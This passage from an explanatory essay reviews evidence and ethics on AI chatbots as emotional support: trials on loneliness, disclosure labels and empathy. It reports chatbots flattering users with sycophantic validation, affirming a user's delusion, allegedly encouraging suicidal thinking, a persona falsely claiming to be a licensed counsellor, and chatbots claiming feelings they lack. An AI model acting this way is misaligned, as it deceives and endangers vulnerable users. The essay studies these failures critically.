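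More empathic replies don't seem to create a stronger relationship either. The meta-analysis that Yesil summarises found that generative chatbots showed more empathy than older programs with scripted replies, but users' alliance with them was no stronger than with other conversational programs. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* compares two versions of the therapy app Woebot, one generative and one scripted. Users rated the generative version higher for empathic listening, but after two weeks both groups had a similar bond with the app and were similarly satisfied. People may quickly get used to well-phrased sympathy, or care more about whether the app is useful.

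### Loneliness and dependence

Conversation with a chatbot can reduce loneliness in the short term, according to earlier studies cited in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). It might also make it easier to stay at home. For the paper's own four-week experiment, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day. They randomly assigned people to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

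None of these differences had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. But people who chose to use the chatbot more tended to have worse results, whichever version they had.

The experiment can't show that heavy use makes users lonely, though many people have taken its results as proof. The researchers assigned the voices and topics at random but let people decide how long to talk. Someone whose relationship has just ended may be lonelier and also have more to say to a chatbot. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of ordinary use made people more or less lonely.

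The Kai trial shows that heavy use can be a misleading warning sign. Very lonely students used Kai about twice as much as less lonely ones, and their anxiety fell more. But students chose how much to use Kai, so this doesn't prove that using it more helped them. Shoshani and colleagues also warn that relying on AI could discourage people from building human relationships.

In a 2025 trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, 2,302 British adults had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked about less personal matters, such as hobbies. About three quarters of those who received personal advice later said they had followed it. Two to three weeks after the conversation, their well-being was no better than the comparison group's.

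In the model of warmth and mistaken guidance, this would mean that people often follow the advice but gain nothing from it on average. Perhaps most of the advice was harmless and obvious, or good advice helped some people about as much as bad advice hurt others. A single conversation may also be too little to change someone's general well-being, even if it settles one problem.

Another set of experiments by researchers at the institute and elsewhere, with 3,532 participants, changed a language model's inner workings to make it act more or less eager to form a relationship with the user. People enjoyed the eager versions at first, but the appeal faded over a month of regular conversations. Meanwhile, they showed more signs of attachment and became more interested in having an AI companion. The month of conversations brought no detectable benefit to their psychological or social health.

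This is stronger evidence about dependence than a correlation with heavy use, because people were randomly assigned a version. But a month is short, and attachment isn't necessarily harmful. People also get attached to pets and radio presenters. Attachment becomes a problem if the assistant takes up time and trust that would have gone to people who could help more, and measuring that would take much longer.

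### Advice that takes the user's side

A chatbot can also affect people who aren't in the conversation. Suppose a woman shouts at her brother for arriving late at their father's birthday, without asking why he was late, and then tells a chatbot about it. The chatbot doesn't ask why either, and replies that her anger makes sense and that she deserves to have her time respected. She feels better, but she may now be less likely to phone him.

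Myra Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford University, and her colleagues tested this kind of reply in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They first found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then ran two randomised experiments with a total of 1,604 participants. In one, participants read an AI's reply about a dispute while imagining themselves as the person whom most readers of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. In the other, they chatted with an AI about a real conflict from their own lives. In both experiments, the AI took the user's side with some participants and not with others.

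| Effect of sycophantic replies, compared with non-sycophantic ones | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 28% lower | 10% lower |

Participants nevertheless rated the quality of the sycophantic replies about 9% higher. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Training on such ratings could therefore make assistants more sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues found the effects across a broad range of people, not only among the vulnerable or those unfamiliar with technology.

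The sycophantic replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, which may partly explain the result. A friend who heard about the birthday might ask whether the brother had been stuck at work, while an assistant that only validates the woman's anger keeps her attention on herself.

The smaller effects in the real conflicts are probably the better guide to everyday life, since people know more about their own quarrels and have firmer opinions about them. The researchers measured people's intentions straight after the exchange, not whether they later apologised. They also compared two kinds of AI advice, so some of the gap may come from the non-sycophantic AI persuading people that they were at fault. Repairing a relationship isn't always right, either. Someone whose partner hits them may need an ally who says that the partner is to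 blame.

Even so, this is the clearest experimental evidence that people can prefer advice that is worse for them and for others. An assistant can be empathic without being sycophantic. It could tell the woman that being kept waiting on such a day must have hurt, and then ask what her brother said.

### Delusions, suicides and lawsuits

In a small number of widely reported cases, people have become deluded or died after using a chatbot for a long time. In one, a Canadian man spent about 300 hours over three weeks in 2025 talking to ChatGPT about what he came to believe was a revolutionary mathematical theory. He repeatedly asked whether he was imagining things, and ChatGPT assured him that he wasn't. After consulting another chatbot, he realised he had been deluded. Journalists often call such cases "AI psychosis", which isn't a medical diagnosis.

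Several families have gone to court over suicides:

- In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, a company that lets users talk to invented characters, after the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025, a judge let most of the case go ahead. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which was also a defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.
- In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT told him to seek help more than 100 times.
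- In November 2025, seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed, four over suicides and three over delusions or other psychological harm.

A settlement doesn't decide whether the allegations in these complaints are true. As of January 2026, no court had ruled that a chatbot caused a suicide.

Conversation records can show that a chatbot gave a dangerous reply, such as agreeing with a delusion or helping someone hide a suicide plan. Such a reply is a serious failure even if it changed nothing that followed, but the records can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot. Someone who is becoming psychotic may stay up all night typing because of the illness, and the replies may then make it worse. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which makes harmful influence more plausible in these cases.

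Individual cases also can't show how common the harm is. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users, those shares would be 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. These figures show how many people in crisis may be talking to ChatGPT, but not how many of them it has harmed or helped.

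Some users would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect. The worldwide suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 72,000 out of 800 million users would die by suicide each year, and many of them would probably have used a chatbot in their last weeks. Chatbots could raise or lower that number by thousands, and no one could tell from news reports.

SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes an August 2026 review of 119 papers on the mental health harms of AI chatbots. The reviewers catalogued 22 types of harm but concluded that it remains unclear how often problems such as sycophancy occur and how much they affect users.

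We can't get the answer from the outcome trials either, because they mostly excluded the people at greatest risk and are too small to detect rare, serious harm. McFadyen and colleagues turned away anyone who reported being at risk of self-harm, and Shoshani and colleagues excluded people with severe psychiatric disorders. If a chatbot seriously harmed 1 user in 10,000, a trial with 329 users, like Kai's, would have about a 3% chance of including at least one such person. At the same rate, 80,000 of 800 million users would be seriously harmed.

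## Does the support still work when people know it comes from a machine?

People tend to rate a supportive message as less empathic if they believe an AI wrote it. In most experiments the drop is between a quarter and a half of a standard deviation, and many people still rate the message at least as highly as one from a human stranger. It is less clear whether knowing the source makes people less likely to recover. In a Swedish trial, telling people that an AI had written their feedback had no detectable effect on their social anxiety, but the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

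### Separating the writer from the label

If people feel better after talking to a person than after talking to an AI, the helper's words or people's beliefs about the helper could be the reason. Researchers can separate the two by sometimes telling people the wrong source for a reply. Suppose the sleepless man and three others like him each write about their Sunday evenings. Two get a reply from an AI and two get a reply from a person. Within each pair, the researchers tell one that a person wrote the reply and the other that an AI did. With enough people in each of the four groups, researchers can compare results by actual writer to measure the effect of the words, and by stated writer to measure the effect of the belief.

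Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, used this design with 456 people, each of whom described a difficult situation in their own life. The replies came from Microsoft's Bing Chat or from another participant, and were of similar length. A Korean statistics course, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, re-ran the published data and gives these averages, on a scale of 1 to 7:

| | AI wrote it | Person wrote it | Labelled AI | Labelled human |
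|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | 5.74 | 5.17 | 5.13 | 5.81 |
| The reply captured what I said | 5.92 | 5.24 | 5.44 | 5.75 |
| The responder understood me | 5.79 | 5.07 | 5.09 | 5.80 |
| Connection to the responder | 4.71 | 4.07 | 3.94 | 4.88 |

The AI's replies made people feel about 0.4 standard deviations more heard than a person's replies did, but the AI label made them feel about 0.5 less heard. The label had the same effect on replies that a person had written. In the University of Southern California's announcement of the results (USC, 2024), Wakslak says the two effects essentially cancel out. Ovsyannikova and colleagues also note that people felt equally heard by the AI and by a person when both were correctly labeled.

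An AI that passed itself off as human would therefore have done best, which gives companies a reason to be vague about the source. Whether they owe people the truth, even if it makes the support less comforting, is an ethical question that can't be settled with these ratings. The tie is also with untrained strangers, who are a low standard for a helper. According to USC, the AI detected people's emotions better than the strangers did, and people with a favourable view of AI were less put off by the label.

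### Do people doubt the understanding or the care?

In the Korean course, the label lowered people's sense of connection by 0.93 points but lowered their rating of whether the reply captured what they had said by only 0.32. People seem more willing to believe that a machine has followed their story than that it is close to them.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) also found that people respond better to support they believe is human. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, people described an emotional experience and received a reply that an AI had written, but the researchers told some of them that it came from a person. People rated the replies labelled human as more empathic and supportive, and felt more positive and less negative emotion after reading them. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human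 Behaviour)*, a student's plan for repeating one of the studies, gives the effect of the label in that study as *d* = 0.34, with about 800 people. With an effect of that size, the average person who believed a human had replied would give a higher rating than about 63% of those who believed an AI had.

The researchers also had the AI write replies that emphasised either understanding, shared feeling or care. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that labelling replies as AI-written hardly affected ratings of the understanding replies, but lowered ratings of the other two kinds. Some participants who were told that a person had replied suspected that the person had used AI, and also gave lower ratings. People may now value a friend's polished message of sympathy less for the same reason.

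This pattern is awkward because users have good reason to question how well an assistant understands them. A label that makes people doubt that the assistant cares about them, but not its assessment of their problem, would reduce their comfort without making them more careful about its advice.

Medical advice may be different. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports an experiment with 1,050 people in which an AI label made the same advice seem less empathic (*d* = 0.27) and less reliable (*d* = 0.28). Advice labelled as the joint work of a doctor and an AI did no better than advice labelled as AI alone. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) report in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* that people were also less willing to follow advice if they thought an AI had been involved. In the model of comfort and guidance, this reluctance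 protects people from wrong advice but also keeps them from benefiting from correct advice.

Festor and colleagues' first experiment shows that the label doesn't always matter much. They asked 641 people to rate advice for someone facing a break-up, half of it from GPT-4 and half from people. Readers were more satisfied with the AI's advice (*d* = 0.41) however it was labelled, though the researchers had predicted that only the label would affect satisfaction. The AI label lowered the average rating of the AI's texts from 4.13 to 3.91 out of 5, but the overall effect of the label did not pass the researchers' strict test of significance.

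One possible reason is that the advice was meant for somebody else, and readers who aren't heartbroken themselves may care less whether the writer has ever been heartbroken. The researchers also picked the texts that earlier readers had found most human, which may have made the AI label less convincing.

### Choosing a person and preferring the machine's reply

Outside experiments, people usually know whether they are writing to an AI and can choose not to. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) gave participants this choice and labelled every reply truthfully. In the first three studies, participants imagined a situation, such as arriving to tell their father how much they loved him and finding that he had died. They then picked a reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and rated it. In the fourth study,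 participants wrote about their own lives.

| Study | People | Share of choices that were human | AI's lead in ratings (scale of 1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined situations, online adults | 152 | 57% | 0.89 |
| Imagined situations, students | 196 | 58% | 0.83 |
| Imagined situations, selected human replies | 195 | 62% | 0.18 |
| Own experiences, online adults | 148 | 58% | 0.26 |

People chose humans somewhat more often, but gave higher ratings to the AI replies they chose. In the first two studies, 11 or 12 of every 20 choices were for humans. In the first and last studies, about a quarter of participants chose the AI most of the time.

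As in the earlier rating studies, the AI's lead depended on who wrote the human replies. In the first two studies, five undergraduates had each written 40 replies, and the last few may not have been their best. When trained crisis responders or laypeople selected for their empathy wrote the replies, the lead nearly disappeared. People also rated only the replies they had chosen, and those who picked the AI deck may already have favored AI, which would raise its scores.

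The two preferences are compatible, although Wenger and colleagues call the result a paradox. People chose before reading anything, and they may want another person to know what happened to them even if that person puts things badly. According to the Harvard institute, some of Rubin's participants chose to wait for a human to read their story even though they would get no reply.

Effort might also explain the preference, since a person who puts effort into a message shows that the recipient matters. People felt more heard when a reply seemed to have taken more effort, especially when a human had written it. But participants thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans. They may have been answering as if the AI were a person, or judging effort by how thorough the reply looked.

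In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Wenger suggests that AI empathy may be most valuable when nobody else is available. These studies always offered a human alternative, so they can't show how a reply labelled as AI feels to someone who has no one else to turn to.

### When it helps to know that nobody is judging

The AI label can also make support more comforting. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) asked 600 employed Americans to imagine arriving late for work because of roadworks, and played them a recording of a supervisor being rude about it. Participants wrote about the incident to a "coworker" or an "AI system" and then heard a supportive message. The recording was the same for everyone.

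People who thought the support came from an AI were less anxious afterwards (3.19 against 3.73 on a scale of 1 to 5, *d* = 0.57). They also worried less about what the helper thought of them. In a second experiment with 1,099 people, describing the helper as an AI again worked better than describing it as a coworker, and also better than describing it as a stranger on a support hotline, though the difference in anxiety was smaller (0.30).

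The researchers think this is because people don't expect a machine to look down on them. That would be useful to the sleepless man, who might tell an assistant about the inspections sooner than he would tell a colleague who could think him disloyal. But the experiments took place in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT. They involved a small humiliation that hadn't really happened, and measured feelings only right after the message.

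Rubin and colleagues found the opposite effect on emotions, possibly because people want different things at different times. Someone who has just been told off may mostly fear another judgement, while someone grieving may mostly want to matter to somebody. Sometimes the label may make little difference. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an experiment in which a 25-minute conversation about feelings helped people whether they believed their partner was a chatbot or a person.

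### A treatment trial with true and false labels

All of these experiments measured reactions within minutes or hours. In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) varied whether an AI or a therapist wrote the feedback and, separately, which of the two it was labelled as coming from, during a nine-week treatment. This is apparently the trial that Stockholm University had announced.

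The researchers randomly assigned 263 adults with social anxiety to six groups. Five groups took an online course of cognitive behavioural therapy, which included facing situations they feared. Four of these groups also received written feedback on their exercises about once a week. The researchers told half of the participants who received feedback the truth about whether a human or an AI wrote it, and misled the other half. At the end, participants rated which they believed had written their feedback, on a scale from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human).

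| Feedback | What participants were told | People assigned | Average belief at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a human | Human | 45 | 58 |
| From a human | AI | 43 | 30 |
| From an AI | Human | 44 | 35 |
| From an AI | AI | 44 | 22 |
| None (self-help) | – | 44 | – |
| None (waiting list) | – | 43 | – |

Thirteen therapists, most of them psychology students in their final clinical term, wrote the human feedback. OpenAI's models wrote the rest. A licensed psychologist checked every message before it went out and changed none. Participants had agreed in advance that the researchers might mislead them about some aspects of the treatment. Afterwards, only about 20% accepted the offer to learn whether a therapist or a model had written their feedback.

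People expected less of AI feedback than of human feedback. Before the trial, they rated the treatment's credibility at 35.0 points on average when they imagined human feedback and 30.0 when they imagined AI feedback. 74% found the human version more credible.

The results did not match these expectations. In the main analysis, social anxiety fell from about 40 to the high 20s on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 68, with both AI and human feedback. The final score was 1.15 points higher, or slightly worse, with AI feedback than with human feedback (95% confidence interval −3.62 to 5.91). It was 0.73 points lower among people told that an AI wrote their feedback than among those told that a human did (−5.52 to 4.06). Neither who wrote the feedback nor who people were told wrote it had a significant effect on the alliance.

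### What the trial could have missed

The trial doesn't show that AI feedback is as good as a therapist's. The researchers had decided beforehand to call it "non-inferior", or not meaningfully worse, if they could rule out a disadvantage of more than 3.32 points. They couldn't, because the interval extends to 5.91. They had planned for 480 participants but stopped early with 263. Only 96 of the 176 people in the feedback groups completed the final questionnaire. Among them, the gap in favour of human feedback was larger, at 3.12 points, but still not significant.

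The test of the label is weaker still, because many participants didn't believe what they were told. Even those correctly told that their feedback came from a human rated their belief in this at only 58 out of 100 on average. They had agreed to possible deception, so they had reason to be suspicious.

Overall, the label moved belief by 20 points on the 100-point scale. We can adjust for this as in the earlier example of a lottery for counselling. If the effect on anxiety is proportional to belief, going from certain that the helper is human to certain that it is an AI would have five times the effect that the trial measured. The confidence interval would then run from about 28 points better to 20 points worse, which rules out almost nothing. This calculation is rough, because participants rated their belief only at the end, and how well they had done may have influenced their guess. But people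 will probably believe an ordinary app that truthfully says it is an AI more firmly than participants believed these labels.

The trial provides even less evidence about empathy. People who received feedback did no better than those who did the course by themselves. The estimated difference was 0.96 points in favour of self-help (−4.69 to 6.60), although only 20 of the 44 people in that group completed the final questionnaire. People who took the course, with or without feedback, did much better than those on the waiting list, by 13.6 points on average, so the exercises may account for most of the improvement. If the weekly messages added little, who wrote them and whether they seemed kind would hardly have affected the results.

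One further result does suggest that the relationship mattered. People with a stronger alliance in one phase of treatment tended to have fewer symptoms in the next, while having fewer symptoms did not predict a stronger alliance later. But the effect was small, and Hlynsson and colleagues say it would not survive a correction for the number of tests they ran. It also came from comparing different people, not from tracking changes within each person.

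The researchers registered the trial publicly only in April 2026, when recruitment was ending, and Carlbring had received fees from OpenAI. Neither fact makes the results wrong, and the paper openly reports its changes of plan. The findings also don't extend to an unsupervised assistant, because a psychologist approved each message.

Beliefs about a treatment can matter a great deal in social anxiety. Hlynsson and colleagues cite a trial in which all the patients took the antidepressant escitalopram, but the researchers told some of them that it was an "active placebo", a pill that causes side effects without treating the illness. The misled patients responded less than a third as often as those who knew what they were taking. However, they had been told that the treatment itself didn't work, while someone who learns that an AI commented on their homework can still believe that the homework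 helps.

### What happened at Koko

People who think disclosure ruins AI support often cite Koko, an online service where people in distress receive short messages from other users. In January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter that Koko had used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to help write about 30,000 messages to some 4,000 people. The AI drafted replies, which the users offering support could edit or send unchanged.

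According to Morris, recipients rated these messages significantly higher than messages people wrote alone, and response times fell by half. But Koko soon withdrew the feature. Morris wrote that once people learned a machine had helped write the messages, "it didn't work", and that simulated empathy "feels weird, empty".

Many readers took this to mean that Koko had secretly experimented on its users, who felt cheated when they found out. Morris then said the wording had been misleading. The "people" who learned about the machine were Morris and the team. Users had known all along, because messages written with the AI's help carried a note saying so.

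If that is right, the episode is closer to evidence for the opposite view, since recipients gave the higher ratings to messages that openly mentioned a bot. But they may not have noticed the note, or may have valued a person's approval of the message. Morris's account is the only evidence of how people reacted, and it doesn't compare users who knew about the bot with users who didn't. Morris does report that the people running the service found the messages hollow despite the good ratings.

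### Placebos that patients know are placebos

The closest parallel in medicine is the open-label placebo, a dummy pill that the doctor openly describes as one. In 2010 Kaptchuk, who had led the trial of warm and cool acupuncturists, and his colleagues tested this on 80 people with irritable bowel syndrome. They told half the patients that the pills contained no medicine but that placebos had helped others with the illness through the mind's influence on the body. The other half got no pills but had similar contact with the staff. After three weeks, 59% of the pill group reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of the others.

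A larger trial by Anthony Lembo, Kaptchuk and others in 2021 gave some patients an open placebo, which they knew was a placebo, some a concealed placebo, which they knew might be peppermint oil, and some no pills. Symptom severity, on a scale of 0 to 500, fell by 91 points with the open placebo, 100 with the concealed one and 52 with no pills, so knowing that the pills were placebos seemed to reduce their benefit very little.

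Fendel and colleagues pooled 60 trials of open-label placebos in a 2025 meta-analysis and found an average benefit of 0.35 standard deviations over control groups. The benefit was 0.47 among patients and 0.29 among healthy volunteers. It was 0.39 for self-reported outcomes but only 0.09 for objective measurements. Participants know which group they are in, so some of the benefit may come from wanting to give the researchers a good result, or from disappointment among those who got nothing.

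These trials make it more plausible that AI support could still help people who know it comes from a machine, but the two cases differ in two ways. A patient who takes an open placebo learns that the pill has no active ingredient, but still gets it from a doctor who may care about them, whereas the user of an AI learns that the helper is not a person. The doctor also explains why the pill might work anyway, and a user who is told only "I am an AI" gets no such reason for hope.

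Unlike a sugar pill, an assistant's reply may contain a useful idea that works whoever suggested it, so its benefit might survive disclosure better than a placebo's does. The reply may also contain bad advice, such as telling the sleepless man to leave his predecessor's files alone for six months.

### Could repeated reminders do harm?

Some American states now require certain chatbots to remind users every few hours that the chatbot isn't human. This is meant to stop people from becoming too attached or losing touch with reality. The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that such reminders may not work and could hurt the people they are meant to protect.

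They point out that most people who confide in a chatbot already know what it is. Many confide in it because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip, so a reminder might encourage them to reveal more and become more attached. And if a chatbot is the only thing that makes an isolated person feel supported, a reminder that it isn't human may deepen their loneliness. Suppose a widow tells a chatbot at two in the morning that she can't bear the empty house, and a notice appears reminding her that it's a machine. She already knows this, and the notice may also remind her that she has nobody else to talk to.

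The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Raveendhran and Foulk's experiments support the claim that people feel less judged by a machine, and Rubin and colleagues' results suggest that an AI label can make people feel worse. But those experiments changed what people believed about a single message. Reminding someone who already knows they are talking to a machine mainly draws their attention to that fact, which could have a stronger or weaker effect. The Swedish trial found no sign of harm from telling people that an AI was writing to them over nine weeks, but those people also had a course of treatment, and many doubted that the writer was an AI.

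Earlier work by Laestadius and others gives some support to both sides. They analysed 582 online posts about Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner, and found that some people had become emotionally dependent on it. Some felt that Replika had needs and that they had to look after it. Reminding such a person that Replika is a program might distress them, but it might also relieve them of that responsibility. The posts can't show which is more common, because people who write about Replika online may be unusually attached to it, and the study didn't assign people to see reminders or not.

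The timing and wording of the reminder probably also matter. A reminder at the start of a conversation is unlikely to hurt someone who chose to open the app, but the same words could feel like a rejection if they appear just after the person mentions suicide. A trial could compare these timings by randomly varying when lonely, regular users see the reminder, then tracking their loneliness and contact with other people over several months.

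## Is it dishonest for an assistant to express empathy?

An assistant can express empathy honestly as long as it doesn't claim more than is true. "That sounds hard" is usually a fair reply to someone who has described something hard, but "I know how that feels" is misleading if it suggests the assistant has been through the same thing. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether empathy from a machine has much value and how wrong it is for a machine to pretend to care. Falsely claiming to have understood may do more damage than pretending to care, because users act on that claim.

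An assistant's words can mislead people whether or not it intends to deceive them, and companies decide how their assistants talk. Lying takes an intention to deceive, and nobody knows whether a language model has intentions. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, note that people often describe chatbots' output as "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, roughly talk without regard for whether it is true. A workable test of dishonesty that doesn't depend on intentions is whether a reply would give a reasonable user a false belief.

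### Four false beliefs

A kind reply could lead a user to believe, wrongly, that the assistant:

- is a human being
- has feelings
- cares about the user
- has understood what the user means and needs

Honesty is easiest to judge when the question is whether the helper is human. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a Character.AI persona called THERAPIST that claims to be a licensed counsellor and had taken part in over 40 million conversations. A small notice at the bottom of the page tells users that it is an AI and to treat everything it says as fiction. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024), who welcome AI empathy in *In praise of empathic AI*, still call it "dishonest and manipulative" to offer such empathy without being transparent about its source.

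Someone who knows that the helper is a machine can still be wrong about whether it feels, cares or understands. Even in people, feeling and caring don't always occur together. A nurse at the end of a night shift may feel nothing in particular and still check on a frightened patient every half hour. Part of caring is therefore putting the person's interests first in how one acts. An assistant that flatters users to keep them typing fails at this whether or not it has feelings.

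Users can partly check whether an assistant has understood them. The sleepless man knows about the missing inspections, so if an assistant blames self-doubt, he could notice that it has misunderstood him. He has no similar way to check whether it feels anything.

### "I understand how hard this is" and "That sounds hard"

These two sentences seem to do the same job, but they claim different things.

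| Possible false belief | "I understand how hard this is" | "That sounds hard" |
|---|---|---|
| It is human | Doesn't say so, but people usually say this to each other | The same |
| It has feelings | May suggest that it knows the feeling from experience | Suggests little about feelings |
| It cares | Suggests concern | Suggests mild concern |
| It has understood | Says so outright | Says only that the user's account describes something hard |

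Someone who says "I understand how hard this is" claims that the situation is hard and that they know how hard. The speaker also implies that they have heard enough to give advice that fits, so the user needn't explain further. If the sleepless man has mentioned only his bad nights, the assistant hasn't heard about the inspections, so it doesn't know how hard his situation is. The sentence is then false even if the assistant has feelings and cares about him.

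An assistant that says "That sounds hard" claims only that what the user described seems difficult, and it leaves room for the user to say more. But the reply can still mislead if the assistant would give it to almost any message, because it wrongly suggests that the assistant has taken in what this user wrote.

Users who know that the helper is an AI will probably ignore any hint that it has shared their experience. They may treat its concern as a manner of speaking, as callers on hold do when they hear that their call is important. But they have no obvious reason to discount its claim to have understood them. In Rubin and colleagues' studies, the AI label hardly affected how people rated replies that emphasised understanding.

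Chatbots sometimes claim to share a user's feelings and sometimes only describe the user's situation. For *That Breaks My Heart*, Oliver (2026) held 12 conversations with each of four chatbots in October 2025, giving each the same messages. When told about a made-up paper cut that left blood on an urgent document, Copilot replied that it could "feel the frustration radiating off that moment", while Claude called the incident "incredibly frustrating". Gemini once answered a minor mishap with "I know how that feels".

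Oliver chose the topics to draw out sympathy, so the study can't show how often chatbots talk like this. Nearly all of the events were also invented. When Oliver made up a story about a friendly wild parakeet that had stopped visiting the family's balcony, all four chatbots called it heartbreaking. A human friend might have believed the story too, but the example shows that an assistant's understanding can depend entirely on what the user types.

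### Does empathy need feeling or effort?

The psychologist Anat Perry argues in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023) that AI empathy lacks what people value in human empathy. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, set out two arguments from that paper. The first is that once people know an AI wrote the words, they can't feel that anyone is sharing their pain or joy. The second is that human empathy takes time and emotional effort, so offering it shows that the recipient matters, whereas an AI's reply takes no such effort and could go to anybody.

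Tagesson and Stenseke reply that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on what the recipient thinks of the helper. A parent's empathy is valuable to a child who doesn't recognise it. They also argue that attitudes to AI can change, and cite an experiment in which people who believed a chatbot had a caring motive found it more empathetic than people who believed it was manipulative or had no motive. The experiment supports their point, but it also shows how easily a company could mislead people by telling them its product cares.

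They counter the argument from effort with a study in which people became more empathic after learning that empathy is unlimited. They doubt that anyone who got a hug as a result would value it less. That doesn't quite answer Perry, because a friend who believes that empathy is unlimited still has limited time and chooses to spend it with you.

Tagesson and Stenseke also imagine an assistant that treats one person as more important than anyone else. It could honestly say so only if it put that person first, even ahead of the company's interest in longer conversations.

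Perry's argument is more about the value of AI empathy than its honesty. A shop that sells glass jewellery as glass isn't cheating anyone, even though glass is worth less than diamonds. If Perry is right, an assistant misleads people only when it presents its empathy as having the feeling or effort it lacks.

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, argue that empathic AI in medicine is either impossible or unethical. They say patients reveal more of their history to a doctor who seems attuned to them, are more likely to follow the treatment, and cope better with bad news. In their view, these benefits depend on the patient sensing that somebody is paying attention and is worried about them. Since an AI can't offer real attention or worry, they argue, it can create that impression only by deception. They call simulated empathy the opposite of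 empathy because it triggers a social response in the patient when nobody shares the feeling.

They also compare an AI that recognises emotions without feeling them to a psychopathic patient, who may read people well and feel no remorse. The comparison is a useful warning about manipulation, but an assistant might not have a psychopath's selfish aims. The aims of the company that runs it may be a more practical worry.

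The medical evidence doesn't establish their conclusion, because it concerns what patients perceive and doesn't show that the doctor's actual feelings made the difference. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* adds that people who say AI can't be empathic because it can't feel are applying a stricter standard than health care, which usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. An assistant could meet that definition, but only if it does understand the patient's feelings.

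Montemayor and colleagues argue that even a conscious machine might lack the motivation that directs a person's attention towards someone in need, so an AI could help only by accident. That seems too strong, since a smoke alarm has no wish to save anyone but doesn't detect smoke by accident. A better argument is that someone who wants to help may keep looking when the usual signs are missing. A worried friend might ask the sleepless man what happens on Sundays, while an assistant that has learned to reply to typical messages gives him a tip about bedtimes.

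They do accept some AI support for competent adults who know what it is, such as a "smart journal" that gives people feedback on their emotions. They object to calling this empathy, because the word could mislead even people who know an AI is listening, and could lower what people expect from human carers.

### Good effects and pretended care

Inzlicht and colleagues ask whether AI empathy helps people, leaving aside whether it is real. They argue that an AI doesn't tire, and that people may confide in it more readily because they don't fear its judgement. In their informal tests, ChatGPT showed no sign of favouring one group over another. They acknowledge that endless sympathy could make ordinary friends seem cold, and that unconditional sympathy could encourage people to behave badly. They would still welcome AI empathy if it relieves suffering and users know it comes from an AI.

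The defence that expressing empathy helps people is only as strong as the evidence of benefit, which is modest so far. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a system that pretends to care is deceptive, and that this is a problem unless a large enough gain outweighs it. That gain should be measured against an honest assistant rather than no help at all. If "That sounds hard" comforts people as much as "That breaks my heart" does, pretending to care adds no benefit that could outweigh the deception.

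Inzlicht and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT used words of shared feeling while also stating that it couldn't share feelings as humans do, and they wondered how much such disclaimers matter. A disclaimer can correct a false impression, but it doesn't make a claim of shared feeling true, so a company that wants its assistant to be honest would do better to change the wording of the claim.

Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, objects to the pretence of emotion itself. Montemayor and colleagues quote her view that simulated thinking may be thinking, but simulated emotion can't be emotion. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) reports her opposition to machines with an emotional façade and imagines a robot that says it is sorry you had a bad day. You could ask whether it really feels sorry. People often regard a person who fakes such feelings as manipulative, and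 it isn't obvious why a machine should be judged differently.

One answer is no, because users are playing along. We can cry over a film character without believing she exists, and users might treat a chatbot's affection the same way. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) grants that this partly explains how people use chatbots, but argues that it doesn't remove the ethical worries. One reason to agree is that chatbots, unlike film characters, give their users advice. If the sleepless man follows the assistant's advice to leave his predecessor's files alone for six months, he isn't treating the assistant as fiction.

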